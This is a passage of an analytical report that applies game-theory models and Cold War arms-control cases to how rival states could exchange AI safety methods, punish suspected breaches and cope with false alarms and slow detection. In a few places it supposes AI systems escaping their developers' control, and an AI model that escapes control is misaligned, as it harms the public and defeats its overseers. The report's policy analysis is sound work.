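Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use a version of Kydd's model with simple numbers. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if its rival exploits it. An untrustworthy state gets 1 if both sides cooperate and 2 if it exploits a cooperative rival, and its other payoffs are the same. The two sides play twice, and each first-round payoff is α times the corresponding second-round payoff. Trust, t, is the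 chance that the rival is trustworthy.

Suppose trustworthy states cooperate in round one, and cooperate again only with a rival that did the same. An untrustworthy state that copies them gives up α in round one, whichever kind of rival it meets, but has a chance t of gaining 2 by exploiting a trustworthy rival in round two, so copying leaves it worse off on average if α is greater than 2t. A trustworthy state gains α + 2 from cooperating if its rival is also trustworthy and loses α if not, so it cooperates when t(α + 2) is greater than (1 − t)α.

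If trust is one in three, a first step works if its stakes are between two-thirds and twice those of the second step. At 10 percent trust, the range is 20 to 25 percent of the second step's stakes, and at 1 percent trust it is 2.00 to 2.04 percent. Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can find a suitable first step however suspicious they are, which is true in the model. But a very suspicious state has almost no room for error, and no government can measure the value of an AI concession that precisely.

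Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played it for small sums of money. They told each player whether their own payoffs were trustworthy or untrustworthy, but gave them only the odds that their partner was trustworthy. They varied those odds and the stakes of the first round. When the first round carried a fifth of the later stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. When it carried twice the later stakes, trustworthy players made nearly 85 percent of the cooperative moves, but fewer of them risked cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the first-round stakes were between these two levels, as Kydd's theory predicts.

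Even there, trustworthy pairs cooperated in the second round at best a little over 40 percent of the time, averaged over all levels of trust. With a two-in-three chance of a trustworthy partner, the best result was 54 percent, where the theory predicts full cooperation. Trustworthy players refused to cooperate in 43 percent of the first rounds in which cooperating would have earned them more. In one of those conditions, cooperating earned 91 cents on average and refusing earned 65. Government advisers may calculate better than students, but they also answer for much larger losses, so a designer should expect good offers to fail quite often.

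Some safety methods are worth giving away even for nothing in return, so a hostile state would share them too. Kydd's argument therefore implies that sharing them is poor evidence of good intentions, though it may still make both sides safer. A state gives much better evidence when it admits an embarrassing failure, or when it is ahead and gives up some of its lead by pausing.

### Raising the stakes on a schedule

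In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson extended the idea to partnerships that last many rounds. The partners set the stakes together, then each decides whether to cooperate or betray without knowing whether the other is the kind to betray. The best arrangements generally start with small stakes and raise them over time. Partners who want to cooperate can do so however pessimistic they were at first, and untrustworthy ones reveal themselves quickly.

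*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) examines schedules that must survive the partners' wish to renegotiate them. The partners still start small, but the sorting is slower. Two governments would also be tempted to skip the remaining small steps after a few successful exchanges, and a patient cheat would count on that. This is a reason to fix the size and date of each step before the first one, and to make it awkward to jump ahead.

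### Steps that cannot be undone

Kydd's players can stop cooperating whenever they like, but a state can't take back safety methods it has already sent. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study cooperation that can't be reversed. In each period, each of two players chooses a level of cooperation, which it can raise but never lower. Raising the level helps the other player and hurts the one who raises it. Disarmament is one of their examples, because complex weapons are difficult to rebuild. Sharing knowledge fits the model even better, because it can't be undone.

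If one player fails to raise its level, the worst the other can do is stop raising its own. That threat works only while the other player still has increases left to make. The players therefore can't go straight to full cooperation, because neither would have anything left to withhold. They also can never quite reach it, because a player that expects nothing further in return has no reason to make its last contribution. Thomas Schelling may have been the first to notice, in 1960, that people have to proceed gradually when their steps can't be reversed.

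In Lockwood and Thomas's numerical example, a player at cooperation level c loses c²/2 per period and gains the other player's level, and full cooperation is a level of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the fastest path that neither player wants to leave starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5, then to about 0.56 and 0.59, and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. The players can't reach full cooperation because, near it, a further increase by both adds almost nothing to their joint payoff, while a player that skips its own increase still avoids the full loss from that increase.

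The two sides can do better if costs and benefits rise in proportion to what they share. They can then get as close to full cooperation as they like, provided the discount factor is greater than the cost of giving divided by the value of receiving. A grim trigger would need the same minimum discount factor if both sides could take back everything they had shared, so irreversibility slows cooperation in this case, but the sides don't need to be more patient.

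How slow depends on that same ratio. With a discount factor of 0.855, Lockwood and Thomas's formula gives these shares of the full exchange:

| Cost of giving as a share of the value of receiving | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 42% | 66% | 88% | over 99% |
| 80 percent | 6% | 12% | 23% | 49% |
| 86 percent or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

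In the disclosure model, a method with R = 4, ΔR = 3 and S = 1 has a ratio of 50 percent. The giver can quickly share methods that barely help the receiver compete, but has to share in small pieces the methods that would lose it most of what the receiver gains.

The steps in this table shrink over time, whereas those in GRIT and Watson's schedules grow. They shrink because Lockwood and Thomas's players know each other's payoffs and worry only about running out of things to withhold. Two AI rivals would share that worry and also be unsure of each other's payoffs. They should probably start with a small step to learn about each other, take the largest steps once each has seen the other reply, and then take smaller ones so that each always has something valuable left to withhold.

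Real safety methods also can't be divided into ever smaller pieces, so both sides may be able to foresee the last transfer, and foreseeing it would unravel the exchange. A steady supply of new safety research prevents that.

Lockwood and Thomas show that players can sustain more cooperation if they can take back even a small part of it, because the harsher punishment outweighs the greater temptation to defect. This is another reason to include help that the giver can withdraw, such as testing services. They also show that, in the proportional case, patient players who take turns do almost as well as players who move together, so a leader and a laggard needn't swap methods at the same time.

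### Kennedy's test halt, 1963

The best-known case of GRIT in practice is President John F. Kennedy's approach to the Soviet Union in 1963, which drew on Osgood's ideas. On 10 June, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Further parallel steps followed. According to Russia Matters, the two sides consulted informally before announcing each one but did not negotiate the details or verify the results. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example".

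An earlier attempt had gone badly. As CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts, the Soviet Union declared in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. The moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. Khrushchev ended it in the late summer of 1961 with a test series that included the largest nuclear explosion ever, at more than 50 megatons, according to a Hoover Institution history. An AI pause announced well before it starts could set off a similar rush of training runs.

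Kennedy's method may have had little to do with what changed between 1961 and 1963. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) suggests that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 sobered both leaders enough to finish negotiations over an idea that dated from 1955. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences treats the treaty as a response to anxieties that the two superpowers had come to share. Both had also completed large series of atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, and the treaty let them continue testing underground. Each side gave up little by halting atmospheric tests and could detect a breach by the other from a distance. Kennedy's announcement probably helped with the timing and the mood, but both governments already wanted an agreement.

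### The Soviet moratorium, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, at first until the end of the year, and offered to continue the moratorium if the United States stopped too. Bidgood and Revill (2026) report in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that he extended it several times and kept it for about 19 months, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

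Ronald Reagan's government thought the offer was propaganda. Gorbachev had told Reagan about it in a private letter only a day before announcing it on television. Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and distrusted any halt without verification. They also believed that the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually large number of tests, while the United States was still building a new generation of weapons. If they were right, Moscow gave up much less by stopping than Washington would have. In Kydd's terms, an untrustworthy state could easily have copied the gesture.

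Reagan did make a counteroffer, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, but each side presented its offer in a way that made it look like a stunt. Reagan's offer reached reporters just before Gorbachev's announcement, and Moscow dismissed it as a distraction.

The moratorium still had some effect. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing, and these meetings led to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. Some historians think Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western suspicion. Its effect is hard to separate from that of later moves in which he gave up much more, such as his December 1988 announcement that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops.

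### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He committed to these steps whether or not Moscow replied, but listed the steps he hoped it would take. On 5 October, Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, to take 503 long-range missiles off alert and to stop nuclear tests for a year. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's leader, announced further measures in January 1992.

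The opening looks like a fast version of GRIT, except that the first step was very large. Bush also prepared his first step more carefully than Gorbachev had prepared his in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television.

Other circumstances also favoured a reply. A failed coup in August had made Washington anxious about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. Bush wanted to cut the deficit, and an internal Soviet estimate put the savings from Gorbachev's measures at about 11 billion roubles. Both countries had nearly finished modernising their forces, and they had signed a major arms treaty in July. Bidgood and Revill can't say whether the careful announcement, the size of the offer or the warm relationship mattered most. They think a rival will read such a signal correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists.

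The withdrawals were large concessions but not very painful ones, so they don't prove that painful steps work. Bush's own national security adviser called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program", and the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its ships. The withdrawals also didn't lead to a treaty on tactical nuclear weapons, which still have no legal limits, and Russia never took up all of Bush's suggestions. Gorbachev's test halt lasted longer than most of the promises. It prompted Congress to pass a one-year American moratorium, which became law in October 1992, and the United States has continued to observe it.

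An AI opening today would resemble 1985 more than 1991. Bidgood and Revill find that unilateral steps are more likely to get a reply once weapons development has levelled off on both sides, and AI development has not levelled off in either the United States or China. Their advice for getting a reply is still usable. They recommend telling the rival privately before telling the public, defining exactly what the step covers, carrying it out visibly, and making it a real sacrifice that is hard to reverse. Making a step hard to reverse conflicts with the need to keep something to withdraw, but a giver can do both by making each step irreversible and holding back the next one.

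### A possible order of release

The table shows an illustrative order, not a published proposal, in which a leader could release safety methods to a laggard. Each row also lists what the leader would want to see before moving to the next.

| Step | The leader releases | Before going further, it wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software for running tests, and tests for false or biased output | An agreed definition of a reportable incident |
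| 2 | A full account of one of its own unpublished failures | A comparable account by a fixed date |
| 3 | An older method for monitoring or containing AI systems, in parts | Notice of large training runs |
| 4 | Regular testing of systems that the laggard submits | Limits on the most dangerous deployments, with checks |
| 5 | Methods that let more capable systems run safely, one part at a time | Continued restraint, with checks, before each part |

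Both sides give up almost nothing in step 1, so it gets them working together but doesn't show whether either can be trusted. Step 2 is the first real test, because an honest reply embarrasses the state that sends it. The leader can also compare the reply with what it already knows about failures in the laggard's systems. A state that plans to cheat later might still reply honestly, so the leader shouldn't share everything as soon as the laggard passes this test.

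The methods from step 3 onwards could make it safer for the laggard to race, so the leader asks for restraint in return and starts with an old method. The leader can cancel the testing in step 4 within days. Step 5 comes last because its methods are worth the most, and the leader splits them up so that the laggard always has another part to lose. The leader would exclude tests of dangerous abilities from the exchange, along with any method that mainly makes AI more capable.

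If the laggard doesn't reply to a step, Osgood would advise the leader to offer something else of about the same size. If the leader offered something larger, the laggard would learn that it can get more by not replying.

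## Choosing the response to a suspected breach

A suspected breach is harder for the leader to respond to than an ignored offer, which breaks no promise. Suppose the laggard has promised to pause large training runs, but there are signs that one is under way. If the leader ignores the signs, the laggard may conclude that it can cheat without being punished. But the signs may be wrong, and retaliating against an innocent rival could end a bargain that both sides were keeping.

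### Five ways to retaliate

Besides the grim trigger, two states could use a fixed-length punishment, in which both break the bargain for a set number of rounds and then resume it. Tit-for-tat, which won two computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod around 1980, starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's previous move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same but overlooks some breaches. Contrite tit-for-tat accepts retaliation for its own mistakes without retaliating in turn.

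The table compares these rules in the keep-or-break game, for states with an effective discount factor of 0.855. The middle column shows the lowest chance of detection at which each rule deters a breach, assuming no false alarms. The last column shows what each state loses on average if one mistake triggers the punishment and no further mistakes follow.

| Response | Chance of detection needed | Average loss from one mistake |
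|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 17% | 13.8 |
| Three rounds of punishment | 45% | 5.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 78% | 3.4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, overlooking one breach in ten | 87% | 2.2 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 78% | 0.5 if both agree who erred, 13.8 if not |

Harsh punishments deter cheating even when most breaches go unnoticed, but mistakes are very damaging. Under tit-for-tat, a state that cheats once and then behaves immediately gains 2. If its rival notices, the cheater gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, a loss worth 0.855 × 3 = 2.57 today. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must therefore be at least 2/2.57, or 78 percent.

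Mistakes under tit-for-tat cause feuds. If A wrongly thinks B has cheated, A breaks the bargain in the next round, B copies A in the round after, and they keep taking turns. Each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second false alarm during the feud can lead both to break the bargain in the same round, after which each keeps copying the other's breach. If the two sides overlook one breach in ten, a feud lasts ten rounds on average.

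*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared ways of dealing with such mistakes, using computer tournaments, theoretical analysis, and simulations in which successful strategies become more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to mistakes, but contrite tit-for-tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation with players that had.

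The mistakes in their study were errors in carrying out a choice, as when a laboratory starts a banned training run without its government's approval. That government can find out what happened and accept a penalty. A false alarm is different because the accused state has nothing to be contrite about. It sees the retaliation as an unprovoked breach and retaliates in turn, which its rival sees as further proof of bad faith. Two states that both follow the contrite strategy could then punish each other indefinitely, each convinced the other started it. Contrition therefore works best if the two sides have a way to agree on the facts, such as a joint commission whose findings both accept.

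### What false alarms do to the bargain

Suppose that both states watch the same monitoring system and use a grim trigger. If either breaks the bargain, the alarm goes off with probability d in that round. If both keep it, the alarm still goes off with probability f. Permanent punishment is worth 1 per round, or 1/(1 − 0.855) = 6.9 in total. The value of the bargain, V, is this round's payoff plus the discounted value of what follows:

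V = 3 + 0.855 × [(1 − f)V + f × 6.9].

With no false alarms, V is 20.7. With f = 5 percent, it is 17.5.

A state that breaks the bargain once gains 2 immediately and raises the chance of an alarm from f to d. An alarm costs it V − 6.9, starting in the next round. The trigger therefore deters a breach if

0.855 × (d − f) × (V − 6.9) ≥ 2.

With no false alarms, an alarm lowers the payoff by 13.8, so d must be at least 2/(0.855 × 13.8), or 17 percent. With 5 percent false alarms, an alarm lowers the payoff by only 10.7, so d must exceed f by at least 22 percentage points, which makes the minimum about 27 percent.

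In this example, each percentage point of false alarms adds two points to the detection rate that the states need. One point is needed because a state that behaves well may face punishment anyway, and the other because false alarms make the bargain less valuable, so a cheat has less to lose. With 5 percent false alarms, there is a 40 percent chance that a false alarm will permanently end the arrangement within ten rounds, even if nobody cheats.

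Shorter punishments preserve more of the bargain's value but require better detection:

| Length of punishment | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 5% false alarms | Value of the bargain, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | n/a |
| 2 rounds | 63% | 73% | 19.7 |
| 3 rounds | 45% | 55% | 19.3 |
| 5 rounds | 31% | 41% | 18.8 |
| 10 rounds | 21% | 31% | 18.1 |
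| Permanent | 17% | 27% | 17.5 |

The two sides should choose the shortest punishment that still deters. If they can detect 60 percent of breaches, three rounds are enough, and a grim trigger would give up 1.8 for no benefit. They may not know their detection rate precisely, though, which is a reason to add a round or two.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) explains why states may have to punish suspected breaches even when both are keeping the bargain and can work out that every alarm is false.

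The model describes a cartel, a group of firms that hold back production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price could mean that a firm is secretly selling more than it should, or just that demand is weak. The firms therefore set a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then start cooperating again.

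In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand, and the firms know it. They still have to fight each price war, because if they excused low prices whenever cheating seemed unlikely, each could profit by secretly producing more, and cheating would become likely.

The same applies to the two states. With 5 percent false alarms, deterring cheating with a grim trigger reduces the value of the bargain by 3.1, and deterring it with a three-round punishment reduces the value by 1.4, even though nobody cheats. A government would find it hard to justify penalising a rival it believes to be innocent, especially at a risk to its own safety, so the two sides should agree on the length of the punishment before any alarm goes off.

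They should also be careful about how sensitive they make the alarm, because an alarm that catches more breaches can make the bargain worth less. Suppose one setting detects 60 percent of breaches but gives a false alarm in 15 percent of honest rounds. Deterrence then takes six rounds of punishment, and the bargain is worth 15.9. If a less sensitive setting detects 40 percent of breaches and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of honest rounds, deterrence takes five rounds, and the bargain is worth 19.9.

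Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, states can also ask the suspect for an explanation. An innocent state could show inspectors the data centre that caused the alarm, and a refusal would be a reason for more suspicion. But an innocent state might also refuse because the inspection would expose military secrets. The agreement should therefore specify what a suspect has to show and how long it has to do so.

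### How people respond to noise

People in experiments respond to defection more patiently than a grim trigger strategy prescribes. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main versions, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

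The payoffs in one version resemble those in the keep-or-break table. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner lost 2. By the end of the sessions, players in this version cooperated 61 percent of the time. They kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 67 percent of cases. Once they had started to retaliate, they returned to cooperation in 33 percent of the rounds where they could have.

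Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people were using and what each would earn on average against that mix of opponents. In this version, the best strategy in use waited for two defections in a row, then punished for two rounds, and earned 14.7 per partner. Ordinary tit-for-tat earned 14.6, a grim trigger 12.3 and constant defection 11.3. Patience had no advantage when the gains from cooperation were too small to support it. In the version with the smallest gains, constant defection was both the most common and the most profitable strategy.

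A low error rate did little harm to cooperation. In the version with the largest gains from cooperation, people cooperated 78 percent of the time with no errors, 82 percent with an error rate of 1/16 and 59 percent with a rate of 1/8. They were also much more likely to excuse a first defection when errors were possible. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records that a 2016 project successfully replicated the study.

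A rival can exploit a guaranteed second chance. Suppose a state in the keep-or-break game retaliates only after two breaches in a row. A rival that breaks the bargain every other round is never punished and gets 28.1 in total, compared with 20.7 from honest cooperation, while its victim gets 9.5. Fudenberg and colleagues found that some exploitative strategies would have earned slightly more than the cooperative ones, but hardly anyone used them. A government with a staff of analysts would be more likely to find them. It would be safer to excuse the first suspicious event but keep it on record, so that a second one counts against the rival even if it comes much later.

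*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* looks at retaliation in a setting closer to an AI race. Its main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs, who played companies developing a technology. In each round, they chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won a large prize, but a winner that had chosen unsafe development could lose everything, with a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

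None of the hypotheses that the researchers preregistered before collecting the data held up. They mainly expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but people chose the unsafe option about 56 percent of the time in both cases. The other hypotheses concerned people's appetite for risk. A later, exploratory analysis found that a rival's unsafe move predicted a person's own. In one version of that analysis, the odds that a person who had just played safe would switch to unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The preregistered statistical model showed a weaker positive link, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

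This is some evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads, but much weaker evidence about deterrence. The rounds of this game are a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma, so players give up nothing at the time by answering an unsafe rival with unsafe play. They may have copied the rival simply to avoid falling behind. In a real safety bargain, by contrast, a player would have to give something up to punish a rival.

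### Would the two sides really go through with it?

After a breach, a grim trigger leaves both states with 1 per round when they could be getting 3. Either could propose resuming cooperation, and the other would have good reason to agree. A state that expects this has very little reason to fear permanent punishment. If the two sides always resume cooperation after one round of punishment, a cheat gains 2 and loses only 0.855 × 2 = 1.71, so cheating is worthwhile even if the breach is certain to be detected.

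One solution is to make the punishment benefit the victim. The cheat cooperates for a few rounds while the victim withholds its own contribution. During these rounds the victim gets 5 per round, which is more than it would get by forgiving, so it has no reason to cut the punishment short. The cheat gets 0 but can expect mutual cooperation to resume afterwards. The economist Eric van Damme showed in 1989 that punishments of this kind can sustain cooperation between patient players even if they can renegotiate at any time.

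Penance also reduces the damage from false alarms. Suppose the alarm identifies a suspect, and each state has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrongly accused in each round. With three rounds of penance, a 33 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a breach, and the bargain is worth 20.3. The three-round mutual punishment in the earlier table required a 55 percent chance of detection and left the bargain worth 19.3. An accused state would also prefer to accept the penance, because accepting is worth 12.7 to it and walking away is worth 6.9.

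These figures assume that the victim can see at once whether the cheat is doing its penance. The victim could immediately verify the handover of an overdue safety method, but not a promise to slow down secret research. Penance also gives each state a reason to accuse the other falsely, because the accuser profits. Mutual punishment doesn't, because it hurts both sides. An arrangement that uses penance therefore needs evidence that neither side can fake, or a neutral body to judge the evidence.

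### When withholding safety help hurts the punisher

One way to punish a rival that has cheated on a safety agreement is to stop helping it with safety, but this also endangers the punisher. If the danger is large enough, the rival won't believe a threat to withdraw help.

Suppose that when either state withholds its help for a round, the added risk of disaster costs both states y in expected damage. In the keep-or-break table, a state gains 2 by breaking the bargain with a cooperative rival, and 1 by breaking it with a rival that has already done so. These gains now become 2 − y and 1 − y, which gives three cases:

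- **y is less than 1:** A state is tempted to cheat, but it would also retaliate against a cheat, so the threat is believable.
- **y is between 1 and 2:** A state is tempted to cheat on a cooperative rival but would rather keep helping a rival that cheats. Whoever cheats first can expect to get away with it.
- **y is more than 2:** Each state helps the other whatever it does, so neither has any reason to cheat.

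Game theorists call the middle case chicken. Suppose a disaster would reduce a state's payoff by 300, as much as it gains from a hundred rounds of cooperation, and withholding help raises the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point per round. Then y is 0.005 × 300 = 1.5, and the threat to withhold help fails when a state most needs it. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms has a similar limit, because a firm stops responding to a breach by racing once the shared danger is too great.

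If y is a little below 1, the shared danger makes the threat stronger. With y = 0.8, a state gains only 1.2 by cheating on a cooperative rival, and each state loses 3.6 instead of 2 in every round of mutual punishment. A grim trigger needs to detect only 6 percent of breaches, compared with 17 percent without the shared danger. But if an error sets off permanent punishment, each state loses 24.8 instead of 13.8. A designer who relies on this kind of threat should worry more about false alarms than about missed breaches.

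A government might also retaliate when y is above 1 if it wants to protect its reputation, accepting more danger now to discourage cheating later. This would deter the rival only if it believed that the government's leaders, advisers and allies would all tolerate that danger. The rival could reasonably doubt this, particularly if they had spent years explaining how terrible an AI disaster would be.

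### What else a state could withhold

A state could continue the safety help already under way and withhold the next instalment. The rival loses something it expected, but its existing systems become no more dangerous. This works only for methods the state wouldn't want to share without a deal.

Withdrawing benefits that have little to do with safety is a better penalty. The leader could suspend access to its AI systems, computing power or joint research projects, which would hurt the rival without making a disaster much more likely. It would have to reserve this penalty for suspected breaches. If it might also withdraw the benefits during a trade dispute, the rival could expect to lose them even if it complied, so they would no longer give it a reason to comply.

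The harshest response is to resume a type of training or deployment that the state had promised to avoid. A rival would easily believe this threat, because holding back was already a sacrifice for the state. But carrying it out directly increases the danger the arrangement was meant to reduce, and the resulting advances are hard to undo. Resuming only part of the activity for a fixed period leaves the state room to respond more strongly if the rival cheats again. A full return to racing makes sense mainly when the rival is already close to a breakout and waiting would be worse.

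Some help, such as warnings about an escaped AI system or an attack in progress, should continue whatever happens. Both sides need these warnings most when relations are bad. A state loses little by exempting them from the bargain from the start, because it would probably never have carried out a threat to withhold them.

A state can also withhold its own disclosures. This is quick, easy to reverse and doesn't directly make anyone's AI less safe. However, it leaves the rival less certain about what the state is doing, so the rival could raise more false alarms.

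### New START, 2023–26

The United States used a graded response of this kind when Russia suspended its participation in New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It also required both to exchange full data twice a year and to notify each other regularly of the location and status of missiles and bombers.

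Cooperation broke down gradually. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The United States formally found Russia in violation in January 2023. On 21 February Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation and blamed American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped providing the data and notifications required by the treaty but said it would keep to its weapons limits.

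The United States responded in stages. In March 2023 it withheld the data due that month. In June it stopped sending most notifications about its missiles and launchers, stopped sharing data from missile flight tests and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It said it would reverse these measures if Russia returned to compliance. It also kept to the treaty's limits, and both countries continued to warn each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

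This response had few downsides for the United States and avoided making the dispute worse. Neither side openly abandoned the limits. The State Department later judged that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, but it couldn't be sure without inspections.

But the response didn't bring Russia back. Russia had already decided to do without the exchange, so losing the American data was a weak penalty. The United States also publishes much about its nuclear forces, and in May 2023 it voluntarily released its warhead total and urged Russia to do the same. The quarrel was mainly about Ukraine, and nothing the United States could withhold under the treaty mattered nearly as much to Russia as the war. The treaty was also due to end in February 2026 and had already been extended the one time it allowed, so neither side had many years of cooperation left to protect.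 An AI agreement that relied only on matching disclosures could fail in the same way if a rival stopped caring about what it received.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did too. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Trump rejected an extension that day and called for a new and better treaty. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. But with the treaty expired, neither government still had a right to the inspections or data that would help it check on the other.

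## Working with late or missing evidence of compliance

A state without inspection rights may still learn of a breach from satellite images, a defector or a product that its rival could not have built while complying. But this can take years, and the rival benefits from the breach in the meantime.

In the keep-or-break game, suppose B cheats for L rounds before A finds out and responds with a grim trigger strategy. B gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. Cheating is then worth (5 − 4δ^L)/(1 − δ) and keeping the bargain is worth 3/(1 − δ), so the bargain holds if δ^L is at least 0.5. For a government with an effective discount factor of 0.855, δ^L is 0.53 after four rounds and 0.46 after five, so the bargain holds only if A detects cheating within four rounds. Keeping the bargain is worth 20.7, while cheating is worth 19.7 with a four-round lag and 21.9 with a five-round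 lag.

With these payoffs, the longest tolerable lag is the time it takes for future payoffs to lose half their weight. That is about 13 months if a round lasts three months. In the earlier example, the government that sees a 50 percent chance each year that the race will end can tolerate a lag of about 11 months.

An unpredictable lag does less harm than a fixed one of the same average length. If A inspects every five rounds, B can start cheating just after an inspection and gain for five rounds before A finds out, so the bargain fails. If A has a one-in-five chance of detecting cheating in each round, the lag still averages five rounds, but the bargain holds because B may be caught immediately, and 20 percent is above the 17 percent required for a grim trigger to sustain the bargain.

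This arithmetic assumes that B's advantage ends when A finds out, but in an AI race, B would keep what it had built. If each hidden round leaves B with an advantage worth 0.5 in every round after discovery, the longest tolerable lag falls from four rounds to two.

### The head start before detection

Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag to their model of two firms that can pace AI development to match safety progress. Each firm deploys a new system a fixed time L after developing it, and its rival sees only deployed systems. If one firm starts racing at speed 1 while the other keeps to the safe pace g, the racing firm builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the other can react. The other firm then races too, but it never closes the gap.

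Their Proposition 4 compares the value of this head start with the value of pacing forever. The answer depends on the same measure of danger as before, the effective hazard, and on the same two cutoffs:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough. This is the deadlock case, with no bargain for monitoring to protect.
- If it is at or above that cutoff, and the hazard never rises as high as (1 − g)α, the firms can pace if and only if the lag is no longer than a maximum, L*.
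- If the effective hazard is (1 − g)α or more, the firms can pace at any lag. Racing is so dangerous that a firm would keep to the safe pace even if it expected no punishment.

L* is the lag at which secretly racing is worth the same as pacing. The table gives L* for the values used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), assuming the hazard is constant above the safety threshold. One unit of time is how long two racing firms take to multiply their profits by about 2.7, and one unit of capability is what a racing firm adds in that time.

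| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing | Cheat's lead when discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | n/a |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Any | n/a |

If the unit of time were a year, the three limits would be about one month, three months and seven months. The limits are longer when the rivals are more patient. For example, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1.2 raises the limit at a hazard of 0.75 from 0.27 to 0.86.

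When the honest firm discovers the breach, it sees only its rival's past position and has to guess how far ahead the rival is now. Its threat to race is still credible, because in the middle case racing is its best response whatever the rival has been doing in secret. However, both firms racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt evidence makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

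Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, follow their internal progress before deployment. Two companies in one country might accept the same evaluator, but two rival states would find that much harder, since each government would likely suspect an evaluator the other trusts of spying.

The model also assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. In practice, a laboratory could use a secret system to speed up its own research, which makes secret progress more tempting than in the model. The system could also escape, which makes secret progress more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that the monitoring needed to deter a breakout is inversely proportional to the time a cheat needs to catch up.

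### When restraint takes time to notice

A state that really has slowed down faces a different problem if its rival is slow to notice. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. While either is still advancing, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

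If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm would rather stop than pull ahead of a rival that has already stopped. A firm that reaches this point can stop safely because it knows the rival will see it and stop too.

Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. Until it does, the firm that has stopped falls further behind its rival and is still exposed to the danger. In the paper's main example, a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. Measured against a firm's current rate of profit, the firm gets:

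- 10 if both stop at once
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

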